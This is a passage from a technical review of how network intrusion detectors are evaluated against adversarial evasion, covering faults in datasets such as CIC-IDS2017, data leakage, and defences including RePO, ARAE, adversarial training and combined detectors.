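Public datasets also tend to give anomaly detectors clean training data, such as the attack-free first day of CIC-IDS2017. Operators cannot count on having clean data, and Mirsky and colleagues warn in *Kitsune* that their detector may miss an attacker who was on the network before the detector was installed.

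The attacks in these datasets are often weak. Catillo and colleagues cite evidence that the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and several other datasets have little effect on a well-configured web server. Hulk, the tool used for the largest of these attacks in CIC-IDS2017, was supposed to make the server hold connections open, but it sent requests to close them.

### Faulty flows and labels

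Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that fault in Hulk when they checked CIC-IDS2017 by hand. They also found errors in CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the dataset's packets into flows. Most web traffic uses TCP, and a TCP connection closes normally only after both sides have sent a packet marked FIN. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the leftover packets, usually two, formed a second flow with the same label. These fragments, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", make up 25.9% of the dataset and about half of the flows in several attack types.

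Appendices contain no attack, but a classifier can learn to recognise them. Engelen and colleagues' random forest distinguished the appendices of different classes mainly by four features, such as header length, that depend on the attack tool rather than the attack.

Labelling appendices as malicious can hide part of a detector's loss of robustness. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 flows labelled malicious are appendices, and that a detector flags all of them whether or not the attacker alters anything. It flags 490 of the other 500 flows, which are real attacks, before the attacker alters them and 100 afterwards. The measured detection rate falls from 99% to 60%, but the detection rate on real attacks falls from 98% to 20%.

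Zaro used a corrected release and so avoided this error. Hashemi and colleagues' study predates the correction, and their count of 230,124 flows for the largest denial-of-service attack is exactly the count in the faulty version. Merging the appendices with their connections and making related repairs reduces that number to 159,048.

The labels were also a problem, because the dataset's creators labelled every flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack as malicious, even if the attacker sent no data. In the botnet recording, for example, the controller rejected about two in three connections. Engelen and colleagues moved such flows to a separate "attempted" category, which they counted as benign when they retrained their random forest.

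| Attack | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scans | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The wrong labels made the classes look more similar than they were. An empty connection from an attacker resembles any other failed connection, so labelling it malicious puts nearly identical flows in both classes. Faults in a dataset can therefore understate the separation between classes as well as exaggerate it. Overall accuracy was 0.99 before and after the corrections, because the rare attacks hardly affect it.

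The corrected scores may still be too favourable. In the original data, the forest recognised botnet traffic partly by connection-reset packets, which are a sign of rejected connections. In the corrected data, the absence of these packets was an important sign of botnet traffic. The relabelling may have created part of this pattern by moving the rejected connections to the benign class.

The packet recording also has faults, including duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and attacks without a correct label. If a researcher draws benign flows from the whole week, some of these attacks may end up in an anomaly detector's training data. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the examination to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and found errors throughout the creation of both datasets.

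### Accidental signs of an attack

Even when the flows and labels are correct, a model can identify attacks for the wrong reason, most obviously by their addresses or timestamps. Engelen and colleagues recommend removing both before training, along with flow identifiers and source ports, and consider it debatable whether to remove the destination port.

An accidental pattern like this increases the measured separation, because adding a feature can increase the distance between two flows but never reduce it. Suppose a header field is always 254 in attacks and 62 in benign traffic, with a standard deviation of 100. The classes are then at least 1.92 apart, even if all other features are identical. A perfectly robust detector would exist against an attacker with a budget of 0.5, but only because of one setting on the test network.

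UNSW-NB15 has a similar pattern. Flood and colleagues found that two types of feature, the protocol and the time to live (TTL), separate its benign and malicious flows with 98% accuracy. TTL is a header value that limits how many routers a packet can pass through.

Flood and colleagues then compared a much simpler attack of their own with the published results of AJSMA, a gradient attack that keeps to certain traffic constraints. AJSMA had always evaded the neural network it was designed against, but it had succeeded only 79% of the time on other networks and 17% of the time on decision trees. The simpler attack used no gradients. It gave every malicious flow a common protocol and a benign-looking TTL, and it always evaded every model they tried.

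The result of a robustness test on this dataset therefore depends heavily on which features the attacker may change. A classifier that relies on the protocol and TTL will fail completely if the attacker may change them, and will hardly be affected if they are fixed. Neither result shows how well the classifier recognises an attack.

Flood and colleagues found that all the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 requested the default page of the Apache web server. In 97% of the attack flows, excluding errors from the flow construction, the server's reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that does not appear in the benign data. A random forest with three features, two for size and one for duration, caught 99.85% of the attacks, compared with 99.88% for LUCID, a neural network that uses 100 numbers per flow.

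This may help to explain why Zaro's tree models were so robust, though Zaro did not check which features the trees used. A tree needs only two thresholds, one on each side of 11,595 bytes, to catch nearly all of these attacks. Zaro did not allow the attacker to alter the victim's replies, so no permitted change would have helped it evade such a test. A real attacker could request a different page. The regularity comes from how the dataset's creators ran the attacks, so correcting the flows and labels does not remove it.

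The same regularity probably doesn't help an anomaly detector much, because a reply of about 11,600 bytes is not unusual. Zaro's isolation forest flagged only 0.3% of denial-of-service flows, as expected from the earlier example, in which attacks fell in a narrow band inside the benign range.

### A simple baseline on Kitsune's data

Anomaly detectors can also benefit from an unrealistic recording. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, compared Kitsune with a rule that uses only the number of packets in a sliding ten-second window. The rule takes the lower and upper quartiles of this number in clean traffic, Q₁ and Q₃, and flags a packet if the number in its window falls outside the range

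Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

With quartiles of 400 and 500 packets, for example, the normal range would be 250 to 650. On the Mirai traffic capture, this simple rule did better than Kitsune's 13 autoencoders.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Detection rate with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

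The Mirai capture lasts 119 minutes. The attack starts after 74 minutes, when the number of packets changes sharply and all benign activity seems to stop. Arp and colleagues suspect that someone merged separate recordings. They do not conclude that the packet count would catch Mirai on a real network, or that Kitsune cannot detect other attacks.

Small changes to the size or timing of each packet would hardly affect the number of packets in ten seconds, so they would not hide the attack from a detector that measures traffic volume. A slower infection mixed with normal traffic could be much easier to hide. Detecting the attack in altered versions of this capture would therefore be weak evidence that Kitsune's model of benign traffic is robust.

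### Leakage between training and test data

Problems of this kind are common in security research. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that each had at least three of ten pitfalls. One pitfall is data snooping, in which training uses information that would not be available in practice. Splitting traffic at random does this because it mixes earlier and later flows from the same attack across the training and test sets.

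A password-guessing tool may send 2,000 almost identical flows in one session. If a researcher randomly assigns three-quarters of them to training, each of the 500 test flows will have near copies in the training data. A classifier can then recognise the session without learning what other password guessing looks like. It may also seem robust, because a slightly altered test flow is still close to many labelled attacks.

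The benign data leaks in the same way, since flows from one user's session can appear in the training set, the set used to choose the threshold, and the test set. This can make the false-positive rate of either kind of detector look too low.

Splitting the data by time helps but does not solve the problem if the same attack tool runs with the same settings throughout. In Zaro's split by time, the later flows still came from the same test network and mostly from the same tools.

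Repeated flows also make results look more certain than they are. If a run of an attack contains m flows, and the detector's successes on any two of them have correlation ρ, the run provides about as much information as

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent flows. With 2,000 flows and ρ = 0.5, that is only two. Ten runs of 200 flows would provide about 20. A detection rate from thousands of flows can therefore be weak evidence if they all come from one run.

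### The same classifiers on three datasets

*An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, Silva and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of dataset affects four types of supervised tree model. It used two days of the original CIC-IDS2017, the same days from a corrected version, and HIKARI, which contains probing and password guessing recorded in 2021. HIKARI's benign traffic is encrypted and comes from the normal operation of an enterprise network.

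All the models used the same 24 features, nearly all related to timing. The attacker altered the features of each malicious flow up to 15 times, using the models' predictions, and kept the values within intervals recorded from the data. The attack was therefore in feature space, although it preserved some of the relationships between features.

Almost every model failed with ordinary training. On the corrected data, all four models caught more than 99.7% of unaltered attacks but at most 0.11% of altered ones, so near-perfect detection did not indicate robustness. The results of Zaro's tree models hardly changed on another corrected version of the same recordings, but those models used 82 features, 40 of which the attacker could not alter.

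Vitorino and colleagues then added one altered copy of each malicious flow to the training data, a simple form of adversarial training. The detection rates were:

| Classifier after adversarial training | Original, unaltered | Original, altered | Corrected, unaltered | Corrected, altered | HIKARI, unaltered | HIKARI, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 74.3% | 74.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 71.6% | 69.5% |
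| XGBoost | 78.1% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 72.0% | 44.7% |
| LightGBM | 76.0% | 73.1% | 99.5% | 86.1% | 72.0% | 15.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 77.3% | 60.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 71.9% | 46.1% |

Correcting the dataset raised every model's detection rate on altered attacks. But the same method generated the altered attacks used in training and testing, so these models might do worse against attacks altered by a different search method.

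Vitorino and colleagues suggest that results are worse on HIKARI because newer attacks are more complex. HIKARI's different attack types, encrypted traffic and far fewer malicious training flows could also explain the difference. The models also wrongly flagged fewer benign flows on HIKARI (about 0.01%, compared with 0.18% to 0.38% on the original data), and a lower threshold there would have caught more attacks.

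The paper also overstates detection on HIKARI by relying on precision, the share of alerts that are genuine. Under attack, XGBoost with ordinary training had a precision of 58%, which Vitorino and colleagues interpret as detecting more than half of the altered attacks. However, it detected only 0.17% of the malicious flows. The test set contained about 4,000 such flows, so these figures correspond to 12 alerts, seven of them genuine.

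### What the features can and cannot record

*Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (Zhou, Lau and colleagues, 2024) argues that some attacks in NSL-KDD and the Kitsune captures are easy to detect because experts designed the features with them in mind. A flood, for example, sends many packets, and both datasets have features for the amount of traffic. Other attacks do their harm through the contents of packets, which the features do not include, so a detector can use only side effects such as unusual timing.

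Zhou and colleagues compared several anomaly detectors on unaltered attacks. Their own detector is a neural network that learns to separate benign traffic from points drawn at random across the feature space. It is trained without real attacks, so it counts as an anomaly detector even though it has two classes. DeepSVDD, one of the others, trains a neural network to map benign traffic close to a central point. The table gives average precision on six of the Kitsune captures. Random guessing would have an average precision equal to the share of attacks in the test data.

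| Attack | Random guess | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest | DeepSVDD | Zhou and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDP flood | 0.468 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| SYN flood | 0.004 | 0.228 | 0.212 | 0.291 | 0.198 |
| Operating system scan | 0.094 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| Wiretap | 0.217 | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.623 | 0.756 |
| Interception (ARP) | 0.761 | 0.653 | 0.651 | 0.690 | 0.821 |
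| Fuzzing | 0.348 | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.246 | 0.582 |

The three standard detectors were nearly perfect on the SSDP flood but worse than guessing on interception and fuzzing. A detector's average score over these captures would depend mainly on which attacks the dataset's creators included.

The choice of attacks in a dataset also affects robustness tests. An attacker may have to send fewer packets to disguise a flood, which weakens the attack. An interception attack that hardly changes the measured features needs little disguise. A dataset dominated by floods will therefore tend to make detectors look robust. Adding a feature that records the harmful behaviour could improve either kind of detector more than replacing the model would.

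Zhou and colleagues' results on NSL-KDD also weaken some of the clearest evidence for closed acceptance regions. In the earlier study by Lau and colleagues, a one-class support vector machine had an average precision of 0.405 on privilege escalation and 0.760 on remote access. In the later study, the same type of model scored 0.025 and 0.262. The two groups share an author, and the random-guess scores are almost identical, so the test data was probably very similar. Different settings or feature preparation may explain the gap. Either way, the advantage this anomaly detector had in the earlier study does not hold reliably on NSL-KDD.

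### From one network to another

A detector that works on one dataset may fail on another network. Catillo and colleagues report that most of the impressive results hold only on the dataset where they were obtained, and cite work in which detectors transferred poorly even between similar attacks.

In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, Flood (2025) found that intrusion benchmarks are much less complex than even simple benchmarks in other fields, on a measure based on how the data forms clusters. Flood also wrote expert knowledge about traffic as formal rules and trained neural networks to obey them. This improved accuracy across datasets by more than 35%, which suggests that networks trained without the rules relied on patterns specific to one recording.

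This evidence does not show which kind of detector transfers better. An anomaly detector can learn a new network's benign traffic from recordings made there, if they contain few enough attacks. A supervised classifier also needs examples of attacks, and an operator will rarely have many labelled ones from its own network. The operator could add attacks from a public dataset, but the classifier might then learn to tell the two networks apart instead of detecting attacks.

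Arp and colleagues demonstrated this danger with Android apps. They trained two malware classifiers on benign apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and the detection rates were 96.4% and 88.3%. When they took both kinds of app from Google Play, the rates fell to 84.6% and 73.4%. The web address of Google Play had been one of the five strongest signs of a benign app.

### What a fair test would need

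A fair comparison of anomaly detection and supervised classification would start with benign traffic from a working network, recorded for long enough to include regular but infrequent events such as backups. The benign traffic would continue during the attacks. The attackers would use several tools and settings against different targets, and the researchers would check whether each attack worked. They would label each connection by what it did, with a separate category for failed attempts. Publishing the packets as well as the flows would let others find and correct mistakes, as Engelen and colleagues did for CIC-IDS2017.

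The split would put each session and attack run entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The benign flows used to set the threshold and those used to test it would come from separate, later periods. Some attack families would appear only in the test data, in both unaltered and altered form, because Zaro's tests did not cover altered attacks from unfamiliar families.

Before testing any complex model, the researchers would try a threshold on each feature alone and a simple count such as Arp and colleagues' rule. If one of these catches nearly every attack, they would look for the cause in the recording and retrain the detectors without the feature responsible, to see whether the results depend on it.

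Both kinds of detector would then use the same features and run at the same false-positive rate. The anomaly detectors would include models with closed acceptance regions. The researchers would choose all settings without using the test attacks. The attacker would alter real packets and adapt to each detector, since an attack designed for a neural network can be a poor test of an isolation forest. The researchers would report detection rates before and after alteration for each attack family, along with the number of independent runs.

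Finally, the researchers would repeat the test on a second network. Both kinds of detector would be trained on benign traffic from that network. The supervised classifiers would be tested once after training on attacks from the first network and once after training on a small number of labelled attacks from the second. Their training data would also include benign traffic from the first network, so that they don't learn to recognise the network instead of the attacks.

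## Which defences help, and can the two kinds be combined?

A defence can change how a detector learns, change how it calculates its score, or add a second detector. Most proposals of each type report gains, but MagNet also looked strong until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that took it into account. The attacker's knowledge of the defence in each test therefore matters as much as the size of the gain.

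### Hiding most of the input

Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, set out to stop autoencoders from over-generalising, that is, from copying malicious traffic as well as benign traffic. Their method, RePO (reconstruction from partial observation), sets a random 75% of each benign input to zero during training. The network sees only the rest but must reproduce the whole input. The loss over N training inputs is

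Loss = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ ⊙ rᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

where F is the network, rᵢ is a random mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two feature by feature. To score a new input with M features, RePO draws a fresh mask r and averages the squared error over all the features, hidden and visible:

s(x) = (1/M) Σⱼ (F(x ⊙ r)ⱼ − xⱼ)²

Suppose four features are always equal in benign traffic and the mask leaves exactly one visible, so the network learns to repeat the visible value. The attack (2, 2, 2, 5) then scores 2.25 if the mask shows one of the 2s and 6.75 if it shows the 5. An ordinary autoencoder that reconstructs every feature as the average of the four would give it only 1.69. But (5, 5, 5, 5) scores zero under any mask, so masking doesn't stop an attacker who can make all the features agree.

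A mask can by chance hide the features needed to reconstruct a benign input and so cause a false alert. A variant called RePO+ therefore scores each input under 100 masks, divides the scores into five groups of 20, and adds up the lowest score from each group.

Hashemi and Keller tested RePO+ on CIC-IDS2017 against the anomaly detectors from the earlier study by Hashemi and colleagues, using the same attack methods. These are the average detection rates:

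| Detector | Input | Unaltered attacks, 1% false-positive rate | Altered attacks, 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune (autoencoders) | Packets | 5.7% | – |
| Kitsune (Gaussian mixture) | Packets | 0.4% | 16.6% |
| RePO+ | Packets | 34.8% | 62.1% |
| DAGMM | Flows | 4.9% | 35.2% |
| BiGAN | Flows | 15.1% | 35.7% |
| RePO+ | Flows | 25.5% | 47.0% |

The paper's headline gains of up to 29% on unaltered attacks and 45% on altered ones are in percentage points, and both come from the packet version. The gains on flows were 10 and 12 points. The packet version of RePO+ lost only 2.4 points when the attacks were altered, compared with about 27 for Kitsune.

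These gains are only over other anomaly detectors, since Hashemi and Keller did not test a supervised classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best version still missed about two-thirds of unaltered attacks, and they give no results for altered attacks at that rate. The packet version also used port numbers and time-to-live values, and these can reveal which machines on a test network carried out the attacks.

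The attack only partly accounted for the randomness. The attacker had a full copy of the detector, tried changes on it and kept those that brought the score below the threshold. The real detector then drew different masks, so some altered traffic scored higher on it than on the copy. The attacker did not average over many draws or aim for a safety margin. Suppose the threshold is 10 and an altered flow's score varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.5. If its average score is 9.8, the real detector flags it about 34% of the time. Lowering the average to 9.0 cuts that to about 2%. Combining 100 masks also reduces the variation between draws, which makes the score easier for an attacker to predict.

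### Searching for the closest copy

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also fall sharply after a small change to the input. *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with the approximate projection autoencoder (APAE), which adjusts the latent code before calculating the anomaly score.

The idea comes from an ideal detector that always finds the closest copy the network could produce. Let e(x) be the distance from x to that copy. If an attacker changes x to y, and the change has length at most ε, then

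|e(y) − e(x)| ≤ ε

because the copy closest to x is at most e(x) + ε away from y, and the same argument works in reverse. An attack with an error of 5 would need a change of at least 3 to get below a threshold of 2.

Finding the closest copy exactly is impractical, so APAE starts with the encoder's code z and improves it by gradient descent:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − α ∇ ‖x − Dec(zₜ)‖²

where Dec is the decoder, α is the step size and the gradient is with respect to the code. APAE also divides each feature's error by a typical error for that feature, so that features the network always copies badly do not dominate the score. Goodge and colleagues tested it on data from a physical test plant, with real attacks on the plant as the anomalies.

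The guarantee limits how fast the error can fall, but it doesn't ensure that attacks start with a large error. The linear autoencoder in the earlier diagonal example already finds the closest copy, so APAE's search would change nothing. The autoencoder copies the flow (3, 1) as (2, 2), an error of about 1.41, and an attacker can remove the whole error with a change of exactly that length. In practice, gradient descent may stop before it reaches the closest copy, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

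### Training autoencoders on altered inputs

Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, changed the training instead. For each normal input x, their method finds the permitted change that moves the code furthest:

δ* = the δ that maximises ‖Enc(x + δ) − Enc(x)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where Enc is the encoder. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − Dec(Enc(x + δ*))‖² + γ ‖Enc(x + δ*) − Enc(x)‖²

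The first term trains the network to recover the original from the altered input, and the second, with γ = 0.1, keeps the two codes close together. This is meant to stop the network from relying on generic details that would let it copy any input. After training on handwritten 8s, the network reconstructed a 1 as an 8, so the 1 had a large reconstruction error.

On unaltered medical images, ARAE had an AUROC of 0.848 for brain haemorrhages and 0.970 for tumours, compared with 0.816 and 0.956 for the next best method. Salehi and colleagues used no intrusion data. Based on their own experiments, Bouman and Heskes doubt that the kind of training ARAE uses produces a reliable autoencoder.

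Because an anomaly detector has no attacks to train on, ARAE can alter only normal inputs. It therefore learns to tolerate changes that might cause false alerts, whereas evasion alters malicious inputs. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, point out this limitation and note that APAE's attack changes only anomalies. They used a stronger test that changes both, and found that common defences for classifiers had limited effect on anomaly detectors for images. Their own defence, PrincipaLS, rebuilds the code from a few main components learned from normal data. This discards much of the attacker's change, along with detail the detector can do without because it only has to describe normal inputs. They report consistent improvements for seven detectors on image and video data.

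In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024) tried ARAE's loss on an autoencoder that monitors a simulated water-distribution network. They also tried a loss that takes less computation and uses random noise instead of chosen changes. The attacker had complete knowledge of each trained model and could change a limited number of features by any amount. The average change in the table is the straight-line length of the change divided by the number of features the attacker could alter.

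| Alterable features | Still flagged: original | Still flagged: ARAE loss | Still flagged: noise loss | Average change: original | Average change: ARAE loss | Average change: noise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (all) | 22.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 0.0123 | 0.0215 | 0.0087 |
| 37 | 24.7% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 0.0114 | 0.0082 | 0.0097 |
| 25 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 25.7% | 0.0069 | 0.0107 | 0.0104 |
| 13 | 42.1% | 44.3% | 39.1% | 0.0018 | 0.0210 | 0.0022 |
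| 1 | 60.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

When attackers could change every feature, the ARAE loss nearly doubled the average change needed for evasion, yet the detector caught fewer attacks. This can happen because the average covers only attacks that succeed. Suppose three of four attacks evade the original detector, each after a change of length 1, and all four evade the new detector, after changes of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average doubles from 1 to 2, even though the new detector catches none of the attacks and the original caught one.

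The last row suggests that the original autoencoder missed about 39% of attack samples before the attacker changed anything. If so, its detection rate fell from about 61% to 23% when the attacker controlled every feature, and neither defence prevented the fall. The noise may have been too weak to help, since it changed an input by a length of only about 0.0001, while the average successful attack on the original model needed a change of about 0.6. Neither defence did much harm on unaltered data, where the F1 scores were 0.668 for the original, 0.678 with the ARAE loss and 0.656 with the noise loss.

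### Adversarial training for classifiers

A supervised classifier can train on altered attacks because it has labelled attacks to alter. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

where θ is the classifier's weights, y the correct label and L the loss. The inner step finds the most damaging change to each training input, usually with PGD, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

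An attacker can do more damage to a linear classifier when the weights on alterable features are larger, so the training penalises those weights. In the 50-feature model, the classifier that learned from ten attacks has 49 small accidental weights. The training would push these towards zero, raising the classifier's detection rate under attack from about 27% towards the ideal test's 88%.

Results on intrusion data depend heavily on the attack used for testing. In *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025), accuracy under FGSM rose from 39.4% to 94.5%, with 95.3% on unaltered traffic, but FGSM takes only one step. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, also used PGD and transferred attacks on UNSW-NB15, with a budget of 0.3. These are their accuracies:

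| Network | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| With Nasir and colleagues' additions | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

Adversarial training more than tripled accuracy under PGD without reducing accuracy on unaltered traffic, but the best network was still wrong about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The PGD attack was also weak for its budget, since ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point. This probably explains why FGSM, which moves each feature by the full 0.3, reduced the defended networks' accuracy slightly more. A stronger PGD attack would probably reduce it further.

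The method's main addition penalises layers whose outputs shift most under attack. However, the learned weights on this penalty ended at about −19, and negative weights reward such shifts. The extra four to five points may therefore come from another part of the method.

Other studies found that adversarial training had small drawbacks and uneven benefits. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) reported that it lowered accuracy on unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic from 74% to 73%. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* found that it cut the average success rate of attacks from 56% to 25%, but the improvement was much smaller for some types of attack than for others.

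Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, found that adversarial training with PGD gave almost no overall benefit to a group of six classifiers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Average accuracy over seven attacks was 80.9% with ordinary training and 80.3% with adversarial training. Adversarial training did not help against attacks that added random noise or shifted every feature by a constant, on which accuracy stayed near 50%. These results are consistent with those of Vitorino and colleagues, who used the same method to generate the training and test attacks and found mostly large gains.

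### Adding an anomaly detector to a classifier

If either of two detectors can trigger an alert, an attacker has to find a change that evades both. This helps most when the detectors fail on different attacks. When Zaro held port scans out of training, XGBoost caught 9.7% of them and the isolation forest caught 61.0%. Together they would catch between 61% and 71%, depending on how much their detections overlap, but the false-positive rate could double to 2%.

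Combining detectors does not always make evasion harder. In the earlier two-feature example, moving the attack from (4, 4) to (2, 2) evades both the linear classifier and the circular anomaly detector. An attacker who only had to evade the classifier would need to move the attack just as far.

Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built a two-stage system of this kind. Seven classifiers label each input, and a logistic regression model combines their outputs. If the combined result is benign, an autoencoder trained only on benign traffic checks the input. The first stage also trains on altered attacks. The table compares the system's F1 scores with those of a nearest-neighbour classifier without adversarial training. A generative adversarial network (GAN) produced one set of altered attacks, and FGSM produced the other.

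| Dataset and attacks | Two-stage system | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, unaltered | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| NSL-KDD, GAN | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| NSL-KDD, FGSM | 89.2 | 83.6 |
| UNSW-NB15, unaltered | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| UNSW-NB15, GAN | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| UNSW-NB15, FGSM | 78.1 | 83.0 |

The two-stage system did better than a single undefended classifier on NSL-KDD but worse on UNSW-NB15. False alerts from the second stage, an autoencoder, are a likely reason for the worse result. Soltani and colleagues set the autoencoder's threshold at the 95th percentile of validation errors, so it flags about 5% of the benign traffic that the first stage lets through. If the first stage wrongly flags 1% of benign traffic, the whole system flags about 6%, or roughly 60,000 flows a day on the invented network.

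The attacker did not know about the second stage, the autoencoder. The GAN learned to fool a separate neural network and three simple classifiers, and FGSM used the gradient of another neural network. Neither attack was designed to lower the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the results don't show how well the second stage resists evasion.

*SHIELD-IDS* (2026) reverses the order and puts an isolation forest in front of a vote by six classifiers. Under FGSM on CIC-IDS2017, the system was 84.5% accurate, compared with 72.0% for an undefended neural network. But the published accuracy, precision and F1 scores exactly fit a test of 200 inputs in which 27 belong to the smaller class, presumably the attacks. If so, the defended system was more accurate because it flagged almost nothing. It would have caught none of the 27 attacks and raised four false alerts, while the undefended network would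 have caught 11 attacks and raised 40 false alerts.

Olukola and Rahimi tested their defence, AMDS, against an attacker who knew how it worked. AMDS adds three warning signs to six classifiers: how uncertain the classifiers are, how much they disagree, and how far the input lies from average benign traffic, allowing for correlations between features. It raised average accuracy under attack from 80.9% to 84.8% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic from 98.3% to 96.3%. It brought no gain on UNSW-NB15.

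AMDS was 94.4% accurate under the stronger of two attacks designed with full knowledge of it. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the undefended classifiers were 95.8% accurate under the same attack. The attack also did not lower the combined warning score, so its search was evidently too poor to test the defence.

### Looking for signs of alteration

A second detector can also look for traces of the evasion itself. Bunzel and Siwakoti did this for the PANDA attack, which changes only packet timing. Their first check measures how much of the autoencoder's error is in the timing columns of the traffic image:

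S = error in the timing columns / total error

The check flags an image when S reaches 0.160. S would be 0.136 if error were spread evenly, because timing takes up 32 of the 235 columns. After alteration, average S rose from about 0.04 to 0.32 for camera traffic, but only from 0.12 to 0.19 for address spoofing.

The near-perfect results are weak evidence that this check would detect real evasion, because it was run on images in memory with pixel values that no real packet could produce. A rule that rejected such values would probably have caught nearly all the altered images without an autoencoder.

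The second check uses a small autoencoder trained only on the timing bits, and it examines traffic after conversion back into packets. It caught 98.6% of 1,342 altered windows and wrongly flagged one of 1,342 unaltered ones. But the conversion had already undone most of the evasion, so the original detector should have caught many of the altered windows anyway.

The attacker didn't know about either check. An attacker who knew about them could add a penalty for a high S to the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner did for MagNet's detectors, or change other header fields and leave the timing unchanged.

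### What robust detection implies about classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that readers can use to spot implausible claims about defences like these. A "detector" in this paper is a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error.

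By the theorem, if such a detector fails on a share β of inputs at distance ε, there is a classifier without a reject option that fails on at most β at distance ε/2. To label an altered input, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within ε/2 for another input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search will succeed because the original input is within ε/2. Any input it finds is within ε of the original, where a robust detector never gives a wrong label.

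Suppose a feature is 0 for benign flows and 10 for attacks. A detector labels values below 2 benign and values above 8 malicious, and rejects the rest. It withstands any change smaller than 8. If an attacker lowers an attack's value from 10 to 6.1, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches between 2.1 and 10.1. The only values in that range that the detector doesn't reject are labelled malicious, so the classifier gives the correct label.

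The proof requires a distance measure that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The construction needs no extra training data, but for a neural network the search may be too slow to carry out. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a similarly slow detector robust at ε.

The theorem is useful because researchers have tested robust image classifiers more thoroughly than detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detection defences for images and found that 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known. For example, one defence's reported 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at ε = 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Most of the defences had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to them.

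In intrusion detection, the theorem applies most naturally to a system that labels traffic benign or malicious but can also reject unusual inputs. If such a system seems to withstand changes far more than twice as large as the best classifiers can handle on the same data, the attack used to test it was most likely weak. This comparison requires classifiers tested with the same features and permitted changes, which studies such as those by Zaro and by Nasir and colleagues do not share.

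Tramèr's theorem leaves open whether anomaly detectors are more robust than ordinary classifiers. An anomaly detector has only two outputs, alert or no alert. If an alert counts as the label "malicious", the detector is already a classifier in Tramèr's sense and needs no conversion into one. If an alert counts as a rejection, every unaltered attack the detector catches is an error by definition, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

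The halved distance also matters less for evasion, in which only malicious inputs change. In the example, a system that raised an alert for every value of 2 or more would catch attacks whose values had been lowered by up to 8. But a benign flow that drifted to 3 would cause a false alert, whereas the constructed classifier would still label it benign.

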